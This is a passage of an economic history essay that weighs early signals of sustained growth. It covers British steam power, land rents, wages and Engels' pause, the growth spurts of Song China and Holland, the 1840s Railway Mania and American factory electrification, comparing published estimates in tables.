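| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its greatest effect on growth about eighty years after Watt patented his engine in 1769. Before 1830, it added only 0.02 percentage points to the growth rate.

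Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth installing in most places. The Newcomen engines in use before Watt needed about 30 lb of coal to do work that a Watt engine did with 12.5 lb and a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5 lb. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills had no economic reason to adopt them until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. Waterwheels remained competitive, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when each provided about 160,000 horsepower.

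Crafts's method measures what steam added as it spread. It doesn't show how the economy would have grown without steam, because mill owners might have built more waterwheels or invested in something else. It also omits benefits that engine users passed on to others without payment. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power.

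Horsepower was a much stronger signal than productivity. Steam capacity grew from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 160,000 in 1830, about 5% a year. But contemporaries did not have these figures either. Factory inspectors made their first returns in 1838, and the historian John Kanefsky assembled the earlier figures for a 1979 thesis.

### Productivity and the shrinking role of land

Bouscasse and colleagues inferred productivity from wages and population, averaged over each decade from 1250 to 1860. Even with six centuries of data, they found the acceleration hard to measure.

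They take wages from Gregory Clark's series for unskilled building workers, because these men sold their labour more freely than villeins tied to a manor. They take population from estimates by Wrigley and his co-authors from 1540 onwards, and from village and manor records before that. To estimate how steeply wages fall as population grows, they compare the 1340s, before the Black Death, with the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. The comparison gives a slope of 0.70, so a 10% rise in population lowers wages by roughly 7%.

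All their versions agree that productivity did not grow before 1600, but they disagree widely about the Industrial Revolution.

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, from about 1600 to 1800 | Growth per decade, from about 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and a fixed stock of land | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 (preferred) | 2% | 5% |
| As preferred, but with changing days of work per year | 3% | 6% |

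The gap between 16% and 5% comes from different assumptions about how much land limited production. The English population grew extremely fast after 1760, and real wages also rose after 1800. If land limited production as tightly as before, population growth should have pushed wages down sharply, and only a very large rise in productivity could have more than offset that. But if land had become less important, population growth lowered wages less, and a modest rise in productivity was enough to offset it.

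In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred version, the importance of land, measured by its exponent in the production function, falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. An exponent of 0.54 means that 1% more land would raise output by about 0.54%. They acknowledge that the change can be described as higher productivity or as a change in the economy's structure, depending on how detailed the model is. The economy grew by the same amount either way. But an observer who followed only total factor productivity, calculated in the preferred way, would have seen its growth rise from 2% to 5% a decade and missed most of the transformation.

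Even this rise is uncertain. The model's 95% ranges overlap, at 1–4% a decade for the earlier period and 3–8% for the later one. The decade from 1600 is the most likely starting date, but the simplest version of the model gives only a 73% probability that growth began before 1680.

The estimates also changed between drafts. In March 2023 Bouscasse and colleagues reported productivity growth of 3% a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% from 1770 to 1860. Their published 2025 version gives 2% and 5%. The draft counted changes in the number of days people worked, whereas the preferred estimate in the published version assumes that labour follows population. The article still reports the higher figures as an alternative, in the last row of the table. Specialists revised their estimate of growth for 1600–1760 by a third in two years, so an observer at the time could not have relied on a change of a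 few percentage points a decade.

### Land rents as a signal

Wages alone can't distinguish rising productivity from a weaker dependence on land, because both raise them. Rents can. If tenants pay for land what it adds to output and employers do the same for labour, then

total rents ÷ total wages = α ÷ (1 − α − β)

where α is the exponent on land and β the exponent on capital. Productivity does not appear in the formula, because it raises rents and wages alike. As long as the exponents stay the same, total rents must keep pace with total wages. More people on the same land would therefore mean higher rents, as Ricardo expected. If population grows quickly and rents stay flat, land must have lost some of its hold on production.

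That happened in late-eighteenth-century England. The growth of the two totals can be calculated from Crafts's inflation-adjusted figures for wages, rents, labour and land.

| Years | Total wages (% a year) | Total rents (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1800–30 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1830–60 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Rent per acre fell slightly between 1770 and 1800, by 0.2% a year, while the labour force grew by 0.9% a year. This was probably the best early evidence that England was escaping the limit that the classical economists described. The signal then faded between 1800 and 1830, when real rent per acre rose by 1.6% a year, partly because the general price level fell, and total rents almost kept up with wages. But Robert Allen's separate estimates of land's share of national income keep falling in those years, from 18.3% to 15.1%, so the interruption may come from the rent index.

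Landlords in 1790 knew what their own farms let for, but there was no census, so nobody knew how fast the country's population was growing. By the time Ricardo had two censuses to compare, rents were rising as his theory predicted. Clark did not compile the national rent index until 2002. Flat rents before 1800 were therefore at most a missed signal for landlords and tenants in districts where they could see the population growing.

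The cause of the change is less clear than the change itself. For its first decades, coal burned for heat and the growth of industry relative to farming are more likely causes than the steam engine, which Bouscasse and colleagues mainly credit. Steam engines supplied only 35,000 horsepower in 1800, and by then land's share of national income had already fallen to 18.3%, from 21.8% in 1770.

The two sets of estimates also differ on how important land was at the start of the period. An exponent of 0.54 is more than double the 22% of national income that landowners received in 1770. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that the exponent overstates land's share of income if people cannot easily substitute labour for land, but the adjustment they suggest closes only part of the gap. The two sets agree much more closely that land became less important. Between the 1760s or 1770s and 1860, rents fell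 relative to wages by about two-thirds on Bouscasse and colleagues' figures and by about 60% on Crafts's. Land no longer limited growth as it once had, and some forecasters now ask whether the same could happen with labour.

### Wages and Engels' pause

Real wages were a misleading guide to economic progress both before and after 1600. In England they rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440 because plague had made workers scarce. Between 1730 and 1800 they fell slightly even though productivity was growing, because the population was also growing and the extra workers held wages down.

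Crafts estimates that before industrialisation, the English population could grow by a little under 0.5% a year without lowering real wages. From 1770 to 1820 it grew by 1.13% a year, which left it about 35% larger in 1820 than it would have been at the sustainable rate. In earlier centuries, he estimates, an excess of that size would have cut wages by roughly a quarter. Instead they rose by about 12%, which was a small gain for workers but remarkable by the standards of any earlier period of fast population growth.

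Allen coined the name "Engels' pause" in 2009, after Friedrich Engels, who had argued in 1845 that the industrialists kept the gains. The figures most often quoted from Allen's article are a 46% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 and a 12% rise in real wages. Crafts corrects the output figure to 39% and notes that Allen's own cost-of-living index puts the rise in real wages at 18%, so wages still lagged output, but by less than the popular figures suggest.

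Allen agrees with Bouscasse and colleagues that wages could not have stagnated without rapid population growth, but they differ over the other causes and over how the pause ended. In Allen's model, employers accumulated capital slowly and could not easily substitute it for labour, so there was too little capital to employ the growing workforce at rising wages. The pause ended when capital caught up with the workforce. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that scarce land is enough to explain why population growth held wages down, and that the pause ended largely because land became less important.

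The rival accounts also bear on who gained. Allen's 2009 estimates have labour's share of national income falling from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while the share going to capital rises from 26% to 47%. Crafts finds no such fall. His objection turns on which prices to use. To measure workers' living standards, one divides wages by the cost of what workers buy, largely food. To measure labour's share of income, one must divide wages by the price of what the economy produces:

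labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

The price of British factory cloth fell over the first half of the nineteenth century, so employers had to sell more cloth to cover a given wage, even when that wage bought workers little extra bread. Measured in terms of what employers produced, wages rose by 67% between 1770 and 1860, while output per worker rose by 64%. Labour's share of income hardly changed, at 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Capital's share rose from 17% to 31%, mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

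The balance of evidence favours Crafts on this point. In 2019 Allen used contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes to estimate labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, which agrees with Crafts and not with Allen's own earlier series. The pause in living standards is harder to settle, because it depends on the choice of wage series and cost-of-living index. Clark estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker, and on his figures the pause came in the eighteenth century.

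National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770. Machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for hand weaving, and by 1805 weavers earned 276 pence. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. By 1830 the power loom had brought their pay back down to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Weavers' pay in 1805 was therefore a misleading guide to how mechanization would eventually affect hand workers.

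## Earlier growth spurts that faded

Several earlier economies grew faster than Britain did after 1760, or were about as rich, and then stopped growing. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, called these episodes efflorescences, in which population, living standards and technology all advance and then level off. An observer could easily have mistaken one for the start of lasting growth, because the progress was real.

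Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, describes the usual course of these growth spurts. A cluster of improvements in farming, transport, manufacturing or finance raises productivity, trade expands, and incomes and population rise together for a few decades. Once the improvements have spread as far as they can, productivity stops rising, and population growth absorbs any further gains. Incomes usually stay near their new level for generations, which he calls a "ratchet effect", but the fast growth does not return. His examples include classical Athens, Song China, Renaissance Italy and Holland.

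### Song China

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had several features that people now associate with the Industrial Revolution. Edwards (2013) writes in *Economic Revolution* that iron output per person tripled in the eleventh century and that ironmakers switched to coal and even coke. Kaifeng and Hangzhou probably each had at least a million inhabitants. Edwards argues that modern growth first appeared in Song China, nearly a thousand years before it began in England.

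The evidence on incomes is thinner. Edwards compares a low-skilled worker's daily wage of about 90 wen (copper coins) with the 16 wen a day that the authorities allowed for a prisoner's upkeep. By this measure the wage was more than five times subsistence, while an English worker of the late seventeenth century earned slightly less than three times subsistence. However, the allowance covered only one person, and many labourers had families to feed.

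*China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, by Broadberry, Guan and Li, estimates output per person from 980 to 1850. It finds that China had the world's highest living standards under the Northern Song (960–1127) but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. Output per person fluctuated at a high level during the Northern Song, which supports Edwards on how rich China was but not on how fast it was growing.

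However, the series is a poor test of industrial growth. Van Zanden and Bolt (2021), in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, note that grain output determines almost 75% of it and iron output about 0.5%. If iron had that share at the start, tripling its output would add only about 1% to the total. The weights also stay the same for nearly nine centuries, and silk, tea, printing and shipping have no series of their own.

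An official in Kaifeng could have seen the city growing and coal replacing other fuels, but he could not have calculated output per person. The iron industry was largely concentrated in the north-east of a country of about 100 million people. Like a visitor to Lancashire in 1800, he could not have known how far the new industry would spread.

Jurchen invaders took Kaifeng in 1127. Goldstone notes that output per person returned to its Song level about 700 years after its peak, when China had three times as many people, and then rose no further. Edwards lists several explanations of why growth did not resume. Joel Mokyr blames the state for ceasing to encourage invention, while Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott blame concentrated political power, which let some groups block new technology. Both explanations, like most of the others on the list, rest on changes under the Ming dynasty, which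 came to power in 1368. If they are right, even a perfect survey of the economy in 1100 would not have shown why growth would fail.

### The Dutch Golden Age

Holland was the richest province of the Dutch Republic, and it left far better records. In *The character of growth before ‘modern economic growth’*, van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011) rebuilt its accounts from tax yields, shipping tolls, the books of the East India Company and a detailed census of 1514. The figures below are Goldstone's decade averages of their data.

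| Decade | Population | Output per person (1590s = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1540s | 337,000 | 64 |
| 1590s | 462,000 | 100 |
| 1640s | – | about 100 |
| 1670s | 876,000 | 82 |
| 1760s | – | about 100 |
| 1800–07 | 749,000 | 104 |

Between the 1540s and the 1590s, Holland's output per person rose by 56%, or about 0.9% a year, while its population grew by 37%. Better ships, wind power, peat fuel and land reclamation contributed, and Holland took over much of Antwerp's trade after war ruined that city. Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but population grew at least as fast. Output per person then fell, and did not regain its 1590s level until the 1760s.

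Counting income from abroad makes the plateau look slightly better. The Dutch lent large sums to foreigners in the eighteenth century, and van Zanden and van Leeuwen estimate that by the end of the century the returns added 6–8% to Holland's income.

Growth during the boom was also very uneven. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen find that output per person almost halved between 1566 and 1573, in the first years of the revolt against Spain. An observer in 1573 had good reason to think that Holland's rise was over, but decades of rapid growth followed. In the 1640s, after seventy years of rising output, observers had good reason to expect more growth, but the rise did not continue.

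Dutch officials had more data than British officials had in 1760. They could track excise receipts, the accounts of the Amsterdam Exchange Bank, and the number of patents. Patents peaked in the 1620s and 1630s, then slowly declined. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen estimate that total factor productivity grew by 0.65% a year from 1540 to 1620, fell until the 1660s, and grew by less than 0.1% a year after that. Patents started to decline a little before total output stopped growing. But the decline could also have meant a temporary pause, and nobody had an earlier case to help interpret it.

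Adam Smith's expectation that growth must eventually stop therefore fitted Holland, the most successful economy that he could study.

### Whether any measure set Britain apart in 1760

Dutch productivity grew faster from 1540 to 1620 than Crafts's estimates show for Britain at any time before 1830. A forecaster who looked for rapid growth would therefore have expected an industrial revolution in Holland in 1590 but not in Britain in 1760.

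| Measure | Song China, 11th century | Holland, 1540s–1590s | Britain, about 1760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person | No clear trend | 0.9% a year | 0.2% a year since 1700 |
| Share of workers in farming | No reliable figure | Under a quarter | 42% of men (1740) |
| Fuel | Coal and coke in ironmaking | Peat | Coal (61% of energy in England and Wales) |
| Steam power | None | None | About 5,000 horsepower |

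The level of output per person was no better a guide. Goldstone finds that Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 were both within 15% of the peak that northern and central Italy had reached around 1450. Britain in 1750 was also poorer than the richest districts of China in 1020, if those districts were 1.75 times as rich as the country as a whole. That multiple is an assumption, but Britain would have had a clear lead only if the multiple were far too high.

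Incomes and population had also risen together before the Industrial Revolution. *From Growth Spurts to Sustained Growth* (Monteiro and Pereira, 2007) plots wages against population for cities and countries across Europe and Asia. Before the nineteenth century, wages usually fell as population rose, but in several places both rose for a few decades before growth died out.

Edwards finds four early signs that Song China and England had in common: towns and trade spreading through the countryside, better inland transport, regions specialising in different goods, and more developed markets and credit. He regards them as the first stage of an economic revolution. But only one of the two countries went on to sustained growth, and an observer could not have used these signs to predict which.

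Energy is the best candidate for a sign, visible in 1760, that Britain's growth would outlast that of Song China and the Dutch Republic. Song ironmakers burned coal, but neither they nor the Dutch had steam engines, which Britain had been using to pump water from mines for decades. An observer would have needed Wrigley's much later argument about energy to see why this mattered. *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) argues that modern growth requires innovation on a broad front, including energy, materials, transport and the organisation of production. Most of that innovation was still to come in 1760, including Arkwright's spinning machine and Watt's engine.

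### Goldstone and Broadberry on growth before 1800

Goldstone treats even British growth before 1800 as another of these temporary spurts. He uses estimates by Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors, in which output per person rose by 135% between 1270 and 1750. Nearly all of the rise came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and population fell in both. Without those two periods, the rise would have been 12.4%.

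The second spurt came largely from exports of "new draperies", cloths lighter than traditional English woollens. Industrial output per person rose by 73% between 1650 and 1700, but by only 8.6% in the next fifty years. Anyone who extended the trend in 1700 would have expected an industrial revolution two generations too early. Goldstone adds that if population had grown at its earlier rate of about 0.6% a year, the gain in output per person would have vanished. That calculation assumes the extra people would have added nothing to total output, so it makes the spurt look more fragile than it was.

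In his own *Dating the Great Divergence* (2020), written in reply to an earlier draft, Broadberry objects that the word "efflorescence" covers two different patterns. In Italy and Spain, growth alternated with shrinking, and output per person ended up roughly where it had started. In Britain and Holland, output per person levelled off after each spurt and the next spurt began from there, so it rose over the long run. If Goldstone's ratchet had been normal, Broadberry argues, most of world history would show growth instead of stagnation. He thinks Britain and Holland became rich mainly because their economies shrank less often, and that Britain's first success came when its population recovered after 1450 without incomes falling back. Japan followed a similar path from a lower base, and was later the first Asian country to industrialise.

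Goldstone answers that Holland's output per person also fell, by 18.5% between the 1590s and the 1670s, about as much as Italy's fell between 1450 and 1570. Italy also maintained its level for centuries afterwards but gained nothing from doing so.

Van Zanden and Bolt side with Broadberry on the main point. They accuse Goldstone of picking the peaks and troughs of an error-prone series, so they fit trend lines to all the years instead.

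| Country | Period | Trend growth of output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | 1353–1572 | 0.23 |
| Holland | 1573–1648 | 0.21 |
| Holland | 1649–1807 | 0.17 |
| England | 1353–1663 | 0.02 |
| England/Britain | 1664–1707 | 0.79 |
| Britain | 1708–1822 | 0.32 |

They reject the idea of cycles because every trend is positive. Their criticism of Goldstone's method is fair, but their results weaken his argument less than they claim. The English trend before 1663 adds up to about 5% growth in three centuries, followed by a spurt and then a slowdown, which closely matches his description. The last Dutch trend starts near a low point. Its growth of 0.17% a year until 1807 adds up to about 30%, roughly enough to raise Holland from its level in the 1670s to slightly above its level in the 1590s.

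Their other concern is that Britain and Holland may look different from Italy partly because historians measured them differently, which is a problem for Broadberry. Researchers built the British and Dutch series from the output of many separate industries, but most other early series, including Italy's, come from wages, prices and the size of towns. When two economists applied the second method to England, they estimated growth of about 50% between 1250 and 1820, instead of 150%.

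The two sides also disagree about British farming after 1750. Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that farm output per person rose, while three rival estimates show it falling by 25–35%. Goldstone doubts a figure that implies 84 pounds of meat a year for every person around 1800, slightly more than the beef and pork eaten per person in China in 2018. He calculates that if farm output per person instead fell by 25%, total output per person grew by 0.20% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, rather than 0.39%. Broadberry replies that even 0.20% is modern growth, because population was growing by 0.77% a year at the same time.

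In Goldstone's view, nobody could have recognised Britain's break before 1800, because growth until then was no faster than its average since the Middle Ages. Even after growth picked up in the 1780s, a careful observer would have had to wait until the 1830s to rule out a repeat of Holland's experience, where output per person rose for fifty years and then stopped rising.

Broadberry's reading allows an earlier date. Someone with his figures could have seen by the 1750s that output per person had kept rising for half a century after population growth returned. But the rise was only about 10% in fifty years, roughly the margin of error that van Zanden and van Leeuwen give for Holland's total output before 1650. Holland in 1590 had also combined rising output per person with a growing population, more strongly than Britain. It kept most of its gains, as Broadberry's pattern requires, but did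 not have widespread factory industry until the late nineteenth century.

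## The British Railway Mania of the 1840s

Unlike Smith and Malthus, observers in the 1840s could see roughly what investors expected a new technology to earn, because newspapers printed the share prices of dozens of railway companies every week. During the Railway Mania, between 1843 and 1850, those investors paid for about 4,600 miles of new line, and many of them lost heavily.

### The lines of the 1830s

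The first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. It paid its shareholders 9–10% a year from 1835 (Gareth Campbell, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, 2012), and other promoters hurried to copy it. *This time is different* (Andrew Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that at the height of this first boom, in 1835–36, investors committed to spend over 8% of Britain's GDP on railways. The lines took about six years to build and cost twice as much as planned.

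Shareholders had paper losses for most of those years. In January 1840, shares in the main railways, excluding the three best lines, were worth £14.9 million, compared with the £18.0 million shareholders had paid in. Then the lines opened and dividends rose. By the end of 1844, an original investor in the London and South Western Railway was earning 9.7% a year on the money paid in, while government bonds yielded 3%. Most lines did less well, but the low share prices of 1840 were still a false signal that railways had failed.

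Few people expected a second wave of building. In September 1843 the newly founded *Economist* wrote that "most of the great lines in England are already executed". Britain then had about 2,000 miles of railway, and eventually had more than ten times as many.

### Parliament, the peak and the fall

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage authorised each year shows how many schemes had become serious projects. The figures below come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The investment column is his railway investment figure divided by his GDP figure.

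| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Railway investment (% of GDP) | Revenue per mile open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 1.0 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 1.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 2.4 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 5.2 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 7.3 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 5.7 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 2.5 | £1,918 |

Contemporaries knew the mileage, and from 1843 the government collected systematic figures on revenue. For GDP they had only a few rough guesses of about £500 million a year and no series, so nobody could have followed the investment column as it rose.

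Good harvests and low interest rates started the boom, and provincial merchants who wanted better transport proposed many of the railway schemes. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. That autumn brought potato blight, a poor harvest and higher interest rates, but promoters still submitted about 800 schemes by Parliament's deadline of 30 November. Railway spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko puts the number of construction labourers at about twice the size of the British Army.

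Investors could back so many schemes at once because they paid only a small deposit on each share. The company then "called" for the rest in instalments as it built the line. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this arrangement amplified the promotion boom and that the later calls pushed share prices down. Because the deposits were small, the number of schemes in 1845 also overstated how much money investors were ready to spend.

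Campbell's index of established railway shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to a peak of 1,717 in August 1845, then fell 57% to 734 by the end of 1850. Counting dividends, someone who held these shares for all eight years gained about 7% in total, while the shares of other large companies returned 57%. Someone who bought at the peak lost 44%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which were issued at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. A committee of inquiry found that the company's lines authorised before the Mania were earning 7.0%, compared with 0.6% for those authorised in 1845 and less than 0.1% for those authorised in 1846.

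Most companies kept building through the slump, because only a finished line would earn anything. Parliament had authorised about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848. By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, a little over half the authorised mileage.

### How promoters forecast revenue

Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to estimate what a line would earn. They began with stagecoaches, whose owners paid tax on a licensed number of seats and journeys. They assumed that coaches ran about 60% full and that twice as many people would travel once the railway opened. They then multiplied the passenger-miles by a fare, usually two pence a mile, and added revenue from the goods already moving by road. They allowed for no further growth in traffic after the line opened.

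The method had worked surprisingly well in the 1830s. Odlyzko combines the historian M. C. Reed's figures for six lines, which accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways.

| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million |
| Annual revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
| Annual profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
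| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Revenue kept growing, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 it was within 5–10% of the forecasts, which he attributes to errors that happened to cancel out. Passenger numbers had far exceeded the forecasts, but revenue had not, because people took shorter trips and paid lower fares than the traffic takers had assumed. The public, however, believed that traffic overall had far exceeded the forecasts, so investors in 1845 dismissed the official projections for new lines, a return of about 7% on capital, as too cautious and counted on 10%.

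The method failed when companies planned lines close together. If travellers between two towns could use any of three proposed routes, each company's traffic taker counted all of them as customers, and a parliamentary committee examining one scheme could not add up the claims of the others. John Stuart Mill had raised a similar worry in the 1830s, when he thought it absurd that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable. Both were, because most passengers travelled locally and the two lines ran through different districts. The worry had therefore already proved wrong once before it became justified. In 1846 the House of Commons, overwhelmed by bills, stopped requiring its committees to report on traffic at all.

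On the new lines, revenue was 30–40% below forecast, construction cost about 50% more than planned, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. For example, a line expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year after running costs needed £11.70 in annual revenue. With revenue 35% below forecast, it would take in £7.60 and have £3.80 left after running costs. Since it would have cost £150 to build, its annual return would be about 2.5% instead of 7%.

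### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to know for certain that railways as a whole could not earn what they expected. He takes the traffic takers' own method and applies it to the whole country at once, which removes the double counting:

1. The statistician George Porter had published a total for coach travel in England and Wales, worked out from the licences of 1834: 358 million passenger-miles a year.
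2. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives passenger revenue of about £6 million.
3. Goods brought in a little over half as much as passengers in 1845, which adds about £3 million.

The railways could therefore expect roughly £9 million a year. Odlyzko estimates that investors were planning to have £200–400 million in railways by the end of 1850. To earn 10% on that after running costs, the companies would have needed annual revenue of £30–60 million, compared with the £6.1 million they collected in 1845.

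British railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, 60% more than Odlyzko's ceiling and on a smaller network than he assumed. He attributes the difference to economic growth, which the method left out, but argues that the only forecasting model with a track record was still giving absurd results. An error of 60% is too large to justify the words "for certain", but revenue would have had to be more than three times the ceiling for the investments to pay off.

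At least one contemporary, the science writer Dionysius Lardner, did a simpler version of this sum in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. He pointed out that existing lines needed about £3,000 a mile in annual revenue to pay even 5%. For the 9,000 miles then planned to do the same, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. The article was long and widely reviewed, but hardly any reviewer picked out this passage. By the definitions used here, it was a missed signal about profits.

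Louder sceptics had a different worry. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned in 1845 that construction would drain money from the rest of the economy, which implied that the lines would be profitable once finished. *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, by Campbell, Turner and Walker, finds no evidence that the mood of the press worsened the Mania or ended it.

Campbell partly defends the investors. He collected weekly prices and dividends from 1843 to 1850 for the established railways and for 22 large companies in other industries. For each of the 417 weeks, he tested whether railway shares were priced higher than the others after accounting for dividends, risk and later dividend growth. The result depends on how far ahead one assumes investors looked.

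| Future dividend growth taken into account | Weeks in which railways were overpriced |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Next two years | 0 |
| Next six years | 41 |

Railway dividends rose from 4.4% of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Investors in 1845 correctly priced in the rise but not the fall, which Campbell calls "myopic rationality". He points out that most railways had been paying dividends only since about 1840, and that nobody could have predicted the potato blight or the financial crisis of 1847. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) finds that very few investors were naive, and that railway insiders invested a great deal of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

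The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Campbell's case is strongest for the peak in August 1845, when nobody knew how many miles Parliament would authorise, and Odlyzko concedes that his argument is less conclusive for that summer. Campbell's case is weaker for 1846. Established railway shares had dropped only 18% by the end of November 1845, and they held steady through 1846 while Parliament approved another 4,538 miles and Lardner published his calculation. Two years was also too short a horizon for judging railways, since a line authorised in 1846 was unlikely to open before 1848.

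### What the boom was a sign of

The investors of 1845 were wrong about profits and timing, but right that the country wanted many more railways. Revenue reached £26.4 million in 1860, nearly Lardner's seemingly impossible £27 million, but about a decade too late for the people who had paid for the lines. James Morrison, a Member of Parliament who opposed the Mania, predicted in 1846 that railway profits might reach £28 million a year in "some 20 or 30 years", and they did in 1875. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) finds that a third boom added about as much mileage as the second. The low prices of 1840 and the crash of 1845–50 were both false signs that railways were finished.

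An observer could not have learned this from investors' enthusiasm alone, because in 1835–36 investors had been just as keen on new joint-stock banks, most of which ended badly. The better evidence in 1845 was that 2,000 miles of railway were already open and earning more per mile each year, which an observer could have seen without looking at share prices.

The effect of railways on the whole economy is harder to estimate, and the best-known estimate is low. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel asked what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had never had railways. He assumed that farmers would have sent their goods by wagon to the nearest river or canal. Wagons were so expensive that farming would have been profitable only within about forty miles of navigable water, but 76% of the farmland in use in 1890 lay inside that limit, according to the National Review. Fogel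 then calculated the extra cost of moving goods this way. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* reports that he put the loss at 5% of national output at most. Crafts's estimates for Britain, described earlier, add up to about 8% of output per worker between 1830 and 1870.

If Fogel was right, an industry can absorb 7% of a country's income, as British railways did in 1847, without being indispensable to its growth. However, his method assumes that the only gain from a railway is cheaper transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, drop that assumption. Using census records of manufacturing, they find that many American counties employed less labour, capital and materials than would have been worthwhile. When a railway gave local firms more customers, they expanded, and the value of their output rose by more than their costs. They estimate that US productivity in 1890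 would have been 28% lower without railways, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, whereas Fogel's method gives a loss of about 3% for 1880. An earlier version of their work, *Railroads and Manufacturing*, put the loss at 25%, and at 22% even if Americans had dug the extra canals that Fogel proposed.

Much of the gain in the higher figure comes from railways allowing the country to hold more people, so it does not measure output per person. But the gap between 3% and 28% is a reason for caution about judging a technology's economic importance by the size of its investment boom, because economists with complete census records still disagree by a factor of nine. The newer work also helps explain how railways could disappoint shareholders and still matter a great deal. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the yearly return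 to the United States as a whole was 43% of the capital invested in railways by 1890. The railway companies captured only 8% of that return, or about 3.4% a year on their capital.

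## Electric power in American factories, 1880–1930

The gains from electric power in American factories took about four decades to appear in the productivity figures, whereas the traffic that Britain's railway investors had hoped for came about a decade late. Manufacturers probably first ran machinery with electric motors in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity growth did not pick up until after the First World War. Productivity was therefore a delayed signal, as it had been in Britain before 1830.

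In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy analyst Warren Devine traced the delay to the way factories delivered power to their machines. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) (a dynamo is an electric generator), which he wrote to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

### From one steam engine to a motor in each machine

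Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned "line shafts", metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and overhead belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a room or the whole factory stopped.

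Devine describes three stages in the change to electricity:

1. In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. In the 1890s, some owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric used 43 motors in this way at its plant in Schenectady, New York. This arrangement, called group drive, remained common until after the First World War.
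3. A few manufacturers in the 1890s, and most by the end of the 1920s, gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Engineers called this unit drive.

Replacing the steam engine changed little on the factory floor. Group drive let owners shut down one department while the others kept running, and it typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving lowered total cost by less than 1%. Group drive also made it easier to set up specialised departments, but machines within each group still had to line up along a shaft.

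With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, which saved a great deal of carrying. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Without shafts and belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, and roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery. Firms could therefore put up lighter, single-storey buildings laid out around the flow of work. A breakdown now stopped only one machine, and machines ran at steadier speeds because belts no longer slipped.

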